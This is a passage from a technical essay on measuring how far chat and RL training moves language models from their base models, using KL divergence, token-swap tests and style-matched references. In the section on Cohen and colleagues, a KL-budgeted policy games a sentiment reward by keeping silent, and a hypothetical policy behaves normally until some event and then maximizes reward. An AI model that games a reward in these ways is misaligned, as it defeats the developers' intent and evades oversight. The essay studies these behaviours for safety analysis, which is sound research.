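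Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured this narrowing in *LLM Probability Concentration*. They used the *branching factor*, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token. A value of 12 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Chat training reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of some responses.

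A drop from 12 to 1.2 lowers entropy by 2.3 nats, but the KL divergence at that position can be much smaller or larger, depending on the probability the base model assigns to the word the chat model favors. Yang and colleagues also measured each model on its own text, whereas KL depends on the base model's predictions on the chat model's text.

Yang and colleagues repeated the nudging experiment with Llama 3 to see whether a few chat-style words would also narrow a base model's output. Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied single words where the base model was unsure. Most of the insertions came early, and the branching factor dropped quickly after them. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that chat training steers the model toward predictable continuations already present in the base model.

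Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because the branching factor usually falls as any model continues its own text, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. But the choice of words also matters, since replacing the beginning of a response with random tokens made the branching factor rise sharply.

In a public series of checkpoints from one training pipeline, the branching factor for story writing fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after SFT and to 2.17 after preference training. On a logarithmic scale, SFT accounts for 87% of that reduction, so an SFT reference would already include most of the extra confidence. In the 13B version of OLMo 2, however, preference training narrowed the output distribution more than SFT did, so this pattern is not general.

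Lowering the base model's temperature is an even simpler way to make it more confident. Zhao and colleagues found that Mistral 7B with no examples scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench when it always took its most likely token, with a penalty for repetition. With URIAL it scored 7.00. Much of what looks like learned conversational style in a chat model may therefore come from picking unlikely words less often. The references should include a base model at its best-fitting temperature, because the divergence this removes is due to neither style nor substance in the usual sense.

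### A procedure for estimating the residual

Researchers have carried out most of the necessary steps, but on different models:

1. Sample responses to ordinary requests from the chat model, in its own format, and compute the total KL from the plain base model. Minder and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 2B.
2. Build several references, including a prompt with the chat model's answers to unrelated questions, a retrained output layer, an SFT model and a base model at a lower temperature. Lake and colleagues built the first and Chen and colleagues the second, and SFT checkpoints are available for some open models.
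3. Check that each reference has the right style, for instance by training a classifier to tell its formatting and phrasing from the chat model's. Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate whether format and content matched, on 30 questions from each of two sets.
4. Check what else each reference has gained or lost, by testing it on problems where the base and chat models differ in accuracy. Chen and colleagues did this on four benchmarks.
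5. Score the responses from the first step with every reference, and report the residual in nats, both in total and by position. Chen and colleagues published a curve by position for their retrained layer.
6. Repeat the measurement with prompts of similar length whose examples have a plain style, to separate the effect of the chat style from the effect of seeing any questions and answers. Lin and colleagues compared plain and restyled examples, but only by the quality of the answers.

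No one seems to have completed all six steps for a single pair of models. Doing so would give a range, because the references will disagree. A low residual from a reference that has gained no accuracy would be good evidence that style and confidence account for most of the divergence. If the residual is low only for references that also gained accuracy, the result would be inconclusive.

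## When stylistic differences change outcomes

Whether a word counts as style depends partly on judgment, but researchers can test whether it changes the result. They replace the token the chat model chose with a plausible alternative, let the model finish, and compare the results over many attempts. The divergence at that position is *consequential* if the results change and *idle* if they stay the same.

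### The token-replacement test

Let V(a) be the success rate when the next token is a and a given model writes the rest. Suppose training changes the distribution of that one token from Q to P and leaves everything after it alone. The success rate then changes by

Σ [P(a) − Q(a)] V(a), summed over the possible tokens.

This effect can never exceed the gap between the best and worst V(a), however large the KL divergence is. For example, suppose the chat model says "Certainly" 90% of the time and its base model 0.1%, and answers are correct 80% of the time after "Certainly" and 79% after anything else. The change in opening adds 5.89 nats to the KL divergence and 0.9 percentage points to accuracy. The same chat model also chooses the right method 95% of the time, up from 50% for the base model, which adds only 0.49 nats. If the right method leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and the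 wrong one 10%, the better choice of method adds 36 percentage points to accuracy.

Whether a stylistic difference changes the outcome depends on which outcome researchers measure and which model writes the rest of the response. The alternative wordings also have to be plausible, since replacing "Certainly" with a random word would mostly show that nonsense disrupts a model's output.

### First tokens that hardly matter

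Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, ran this test on the first word of a response. They ranked the possible first tokens by probability, forced each of the top 20 in turn, and let the model continue normally. The table shows results for four chat models on GSM8K, the set of arithmetic word problems:

| Chat model | Probability of top-ranked token | Accuracy with top-ranked token | Accuracy with twentieth-ranked token |
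|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.3% | 87.69% | 85.41% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 77.3% | 92.48% | 90.25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.4% | 96.39% | 90.13% |
| Gemma4-31B, instruction-tuned | 99.5% | 96.66% | 96.63% |

The Gemma chat model assigns its twentieth most likely opener a probability of about one in three million, yet it performs just as well on this test when forced to use it. If the base model assigned the chat model's most likely opener a probability of 5%, the first position would contribute about 2.95 nats to the KL divergence, and almost none of that contribution would affect performance on this test.

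The base version of the same model behaves differently. Its first-token distribution is much less concentrated, and its accuracy falls from 70.0% with its top-ranked token to 55.3% with its twentieth. (Each model was forced to use its own top 20, so the two versions did not necessarily start with the same words.)

"Almost flat" describes Gemma fairly but understates the change in Qwen3.6-27B, whose error rate rises from 3.6% to 9.9%. GSM8K is also easy for these models, so a harder test might reveal differences that it doesn't. Kim and No also compared the responses with the first token removed and found that different openers led to texts with different meanings, with the models reaching the right answer by different routes.

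Training can add divergence that doesn't affect performance, even when it rewards only correct answers. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, so a routine opener is rewarded along with the reasoning that follows it. Kim and No found that the probability of the most likely first token rose steadily during training. When they excluded the first token from the training loss of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, its final accuracy was 84.61%, compared with 84.53% for ordinary training, so directly reinforcing the opener evidently had no measurable benefit.

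### Small sets of tokens that carry most of the gain

*Sparse but Critical* gives the opposite impression. The study, by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by two RLVR recipes, SimpleRL and the less restrictive DAPO. The divergence between base and trained model was near zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. SFT on the same base model changed far more positions. (These figures again use Jensen–Shannon divergence.)

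The team then exchanged tokens between the models, but only at positions where the divergence exceeded a threshold. In one direction, the base model wrote the response and the trained model supplied the tokens at those positions. In the other, the trained model wrote and the base model supplied them. The outcome was accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students:

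| Exchange | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL tokens into base model's text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base tokens into SimpleRL model's text | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO tokens into base model's text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| Base tokens into DAPO model's text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping under 4% of the tokens reproduced SimpleRL's whole gain, and replacing about 5% of SimpleRL's tokens with the base model's erased it. Accuracy changed gradually as more tokens were swapped, so no single token was responsible. *Sparse but Critical* also reports that the substituted base tokens were mostly plausible, and often interchangeable with the originals to a human reader. A person labeling tokens as style or substance could easily have labeled many of them as style.

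Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) classified such tokens in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. On 120 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0% and its RLVR-trained version scored 19.3%. When they substituted the trained model's top choice wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions, the base model scored 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain. In a sample of successful responses to problems the base model had always failed, 74.7% of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, 11.8% concerned formatting, and only 2.2% changed a number.

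The rewordings had an effect as a set, but most of them could have contributed nothing. Finding out which ones mattered would require reversing them one at a time or in small groups.

Some of the benefit could also have come from the base model choosing a likely token instead of sampling at random. To check this, Zhang and colleagues forced the opening word "Alright" and then used the base model's own top choice at the disputed positions. This gave 14.7%, compared with 13.2% for "Alright" alone, so most of the gain after the opening came from the trained model's choices rather than from avoiding random sampling.

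Comparisons like this are needed because replacing tokens has several effects at once. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares different rules for selecting tokens at matched replacement rates, so that no rule scores higher merely by replacing more tokens. The result also depends on which model supplies the replacements. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model supply about 8% of the tokens for a 0.6-billion-parameter base model, which then outperformed the trained model of the same size. The larger model may have contributed knowledge that the smaller one lacked, so the result doesn't show what training the smaller model would change.

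### Consequential tokens can be cheap in nats

The positions where replacing a token helps tend to be those where the base model is unsure. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaced tokens wherever the base model's entropy exceeded a threshold, without using the trained model's preferences to choose the positions. This changed 1.2–8.3% of tokens, and in one pair of 7-billion-parameter models it was enough for the base model to match the trained model's performance.

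An uncertain base model spreads its probability over several tokens, which limits how much KL any one of them can add. At the positions that diverged most in *Sparse but Critical*, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. If the base model gives such a token 25%, a trained model that always chooses it adds 1.39 nats of KL. If the trained model always uses a stock opening that the base model uses once in a thousand responses, that opening adds about five times as much, whether or not it affects the outcome.

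Dozens of uncertain positions can still add up to a large total KL. But reading only the positions with the highest KL would favor rigid conventions over choices between plausible options.

### How "Okay" can be worth 36 points

A stock opening can also affect accuracy, and the clearest example comes from a base model. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) forced the base version of Olmo-3-7B to begin with a period and a paragraph break, followed by "Okay". This opening contains no instruction or mathematics, but it raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 42% to 78%. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%.

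Reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 14% to 65%, which requires a KL divergence of at least 0.68 nats. KL between the base and trained models peaked at the first two positions and stayed small afterwards. When the base model continued an opening written by the trained model, it matched the trained model's accuracy. Most of the improvement therefore came from a small divergence in an opening that looks like a verbal tic.

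This happens because 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces Olmo-3-7B was trained on late in pretraining began with "Okay", so the word indicates what kind of document the base model is continuing. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeating this part of the training on a smaller scale. After training on the edited data, starting with "Chicken" gave 37.2% accuracy and starting with "Okay" gave 38.3%. After training on the unedited data, starting with "Chicken" gave 2.4%.

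After this experiment, it is hard to argue that reading tokens is enough to tell which ones have no effect on the outcome. "Chicken" is irrelevant to a factorization problem by any ordinary standard, but in one of these two models it determines whether the model solves the problem or invents another one about chicken nuggets.

The position of the word also matters. In a related test, inserting "Okay" at the first or second paragraph gave about 70% accuracy, but inserting it at the third to sixth gave 23–30%, worse than leaving it out. Zhang and colleagues found the same with "Wait". Their trained model used it 5.7 times per response, but forcing the base model to write it by a fixed rule lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. A count of how often a model writes "Wait" would not distinguish helpful uses from harmful ones.

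Conventional opening phrases can also affect which requests a model refuses. Starting the Olmo base model's response with "I'm sorry" made it more likely to refuse both harmless and harmful requests, while starting with "Okay" and a comma led to fewer refusals and more harmful answers. Adding the period and paragraph break before "Okay" made the refusals more selective.

### Why both kinds of result can be right

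Kim and No had the chat model continue from the unfamiliar opening, whereas Wang and colleagues used the base model. A chat model has learned to answer the question however the response begins, but a base model has to infer from the first words whether it is writing a careful solution or something else. Gemma's results fit this account, since the base version lost 14.7 points in the test that left the chat version unaffected.

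A preference for a good opening may therefore have raised accuracy early in training, when the model still depended on its opening, even if it has no effect now. Once the model could succeed after any opening, the preference would have become redundant, but nothing in the training would have removed it. Nobody has shown that this happened to Gemma, but because it could have, finding that the finished model is equally accurate after any opening doesn't prove that optimization had no part in producing the habit.

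The interventions also differ in scale. Kim and No changed one token on problems that the chat models found easy. The Qwen Pilot Team changed dozens, at the positions where the models differed most, on problems that both models usually failed. Changing a single token may be harmless even if changing dozens is not.

The results from RLVR also don't transfer directly to chat training. In *Sparse but Critical*, reinforcement learning started from a base model and rewarded correct answers, so much of the resulting divergence probably affects correctness. Ordinary chat training also teaches greetings, layout and other habits that raters like, so divergence that doesn't affect outcomes should be more common after it. The studies described here don't measure how much of the total that is.

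Users care about comprehensiveness as well as correctness. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked chat models to explain or compare things under trivial restrictions, such as avoiding commas or the word "the". The restricted answers scored 17–48% lower on comprehensiveness across seven models when judged side by side with unrestricted ones. In a check on three of those models, the restricted answers kept half of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones. The effects on the three base models tested were small and inconsistent.

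Asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to skip its conversational opener shortened its answers from 448 words to 113 and reduced their comprehensiveness by 40%. Kim and No found that changing the same model's first token barely affected its accuracy. The opener may well have no effect on arithmetic but still affect the depth of an explanation. However, the restriction was an instruction in the prompt, and a model may take "no preamble" as a request to be brief. Forcing a different opener without mentioning it in the prompt would show whether the change in opener or the instruction caused the difference.

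When the models first wrote an answer freely and then rewrote it under the restriction, Llama and Mistral kept more than 90% of the original length, so a thorough answer evidently doesn't depend on commas. Chat training seems to have tied writing full answers to writing in a familiar style, which makes it difficult to attribute the resulting divergence to one or the other.

### KL at the tokens that a reward concerns

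Token replacement takes a lot of compute because every alternative needs many complete responses. *Features as Rewards* trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims and to correct or retract those it made. It reports average KL separately for supported and unsupported factual claims, which relates divergence to the purpose of training and takes less compute than token replacement.

If the training did only what its designers wanted, KL should be concentrated on the unsupported claims. It was 10–20% higher there, regardless of which of the two models wrote the text, though the figures varied a lot between training runs. Even without the researchers' monitoring system, the trained model made about 10% fewer false claims and about the same number of claims overall.

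*Features as Rewards* treats the difference as some evidence that training made targeted changes, but the evidence is modest. With an excess of 10–20%, only about 9–17% of the KL on unsupported claims is above the rate on supported ones. The rest could be a general drift in wording, or changes that a coarse comparison can't detect. The model is probably also less certain on unsupported claims, and training may move uncertain predictions more for reasons unrelated to truth. Comparing claims with similar entropy would help rule that out.

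The starting point was already a chat model, so the reference closely matched its style, and greetings and templates should have added little. Comparing a chat model with its base in the same way would require several categories, such as claims, refusal decisions and layout, each with a separate outcome. This would show where training made changes, but only replacement could show that those changes mattered.

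### Bad results at a moderate KL

All this may suggest that people overestimate optimization when they look at KL. They can also make the opposite error and assume that a policy must be harmless because its KL is moderate. (A *policy* is a model considered as a way of choosing actions.)

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, showed this with Mixtral, an open base model. They trained a policy to write a teacher's lines while the base model wrote a student's. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to an automatic sentiment rater. By design, the policy's KL from the base model stayed within a fixed budget over the whole 256-token conversation.

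With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the rater gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5, which was apparently safer than risking an unhappy reply. With 10 nats, the teacher said nothing only part of the time. A language model that compared the transcripts preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

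The first few silent turns used most of the KL budget. After that, the base model also assigned silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost no KL. In longer conversations with the same total budget, KL per token was lower, but silent turns were at least as frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise people who train language models to watch total KL rather than KL per token.

The limit of ln(1/ε), which helps to explain why chat models diverge most from base models at the start of a response, also applies to a silent teacher or a character who pursues a harmful goal. The more recent experiments with "Okay" give a harmless example, in which an opening change that adds little KL redirects everything that follows.

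Cohen and colleagues also prove a general version for an idealized base model that learns by considering every computable explanation of its data. One explanation is that people will behave normally until some unprecedented event and then maximize a given reward. The data can't rule this out before the event, so the model must give it some probability. A policy that behaves this way therefore gets close to the maximum reward, and its KL divergence from the base model is at most roughly the length of the shortest description of the reward and the event, plus two smaller terms. This limit doesn't depend on how well the people in the data behaved or on how long the policy acts.

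Real language models only approximate such a learner, and the silent teacher is a mild failure, so this is not evidence that current chat models have similar hidden failures. But it refutes the general claim that a KL of 10 or 20 nats is too small for serious misdirected optimization. It also shows that a policy can be close to a base model without behaving like people. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep responding to a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the policy was more than 10 nats from the human data but within 10 nats of the model trained on it.

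### Maximizing and settling for good enough

Even with all stylistic differences removed, KL can't show whether a policy *maximizes*, always seeking the best available outcome, or *satisfices*, accepting anything above some standard.

A satisficer that draws responses from a reference model until it gets one in the top 1% has a KL of ln 100, or 4.61 nats. Best-of-271 sampling, which keeps the highest-ranked of 271 responses, has the same KL by the usual formula, but it lands in the top 0.1% in 24% of cases, compared with 10% for the satisficer. Adding the 10-nat greeting would raise the satisficer's KL to 14.6 nats without making it more selective.

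So we need the right *ranking of outcomes*. The silent teacher looks strongly optimized if we rank conversations by sentiment score, but worse than the untrained model if we rank them by teaching. A reasonable precaution is to try several rankings, including one based on the reward used in training and one based on what the developers intended.

The comparison also needs a *style-matched reference*, because otherwise the greeting will be mistaken for selection. But which differences count as only style depends on the ranking. Reward models often favor lists, so removing lists from the comparison would hide part of what a policy that maximizes approval has achieved. The reference can also include changes in substance, as the retrained output layer apparently did with arithmetic.

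*Token swaps* then show whether the policy's preferences follow the outcomes. For the policy that maximizes the standard RLHF objective, there is an exact prediction. Let W(a) be the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's continuations after token a. For any two possible tokens a and b,

ln [P(a)/Q(a)] − ln [P(b)/Q(b)] = ln W(a) − ln W(b).

Training should therefore favor a over b only to the extent that a leads to better results. If two openers lead to equally good continuations from the reference model, a maximizer of this kind keeps the reference model's odds between them. A satisficer should favor tokens that lead to acceptable outcomes over tokens that don't, but add no preference for excellent outcomes over acceptable ones.

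Gemma's 99.5% preference for one opener doesn't seem to maximize accuracy in this sense, at least when measured with the chat model. But the formula uses the reference model's continuations, and the base model's accuracy did depend on the opener. A proper test would force the same tokens in both models and compare the results with the probabilities both models assign to those tokens, which Kim and No had no reason to do.

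Even a complete test would leave some results ambiguous. A capable policy may recover from a bad token, so when a swap doesn't change the outcome, the policy can be strongly optimized for that outcome rather than not optimized for it at all. Researchers would have to swap several tokens, or block the recovery, to tell which. A policy that satisfices on easy problems may also look like a maximizer on hard ones, where the only acceptable answer is the best one.

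### The case for keeping raw KL

There is a good argument for keeping raw KL as a cautious upper bound, even though much of it may have no effect on outcomes. Reaching a given set of outcomes requires a minimum divergence, and the total can't fall below that minimum, whatever stylistic changes are also present. A small total therefore limits every kind of reliable optimization toward rare outcomes, including kinds that nobody thought to test.

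For example, suppose the base model would take some catastrophic action once in a trillion conversations. A policy whose KL divergence from the base model is at most 1 nat over the whole conversation can take that action in at most about 4% of conversations. This figure doesn't depend on which tokens count as stylistic. Subtracting the "stylistic" nats first would lower the total and strengthen the guarantee, but the guarantee would be false if one of the subtracted tokens, such as an "Okay", changed everything after it.

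KL is also safer for this purpose than some alternatives. Cohen and colleagues compare it with total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any event. A policy within 0.01 of a trusted one by that measure could still do something terrible 1% of the time that the trusted policy would never do, but its KL from the trusted policy would then be infinite.

But 4% is still a high rate of catastrophe, and the bound weakens quickly as KL grows. It also offers little protection against bad behavior that the base model already finds fairly likely, such as falling silent. For the Gemma 2 2B chat model, at roughly 145 nats per 300-token response, the bound is so loose that the model could always produce an outcome that the base model produces once in 10⁶³ attempts. A KL that large is compatible with strong optimization but doesn't show that any took place.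 The bound is more useful where KL is small, for instance between consecutive versions of a chat model that share the same conventions.
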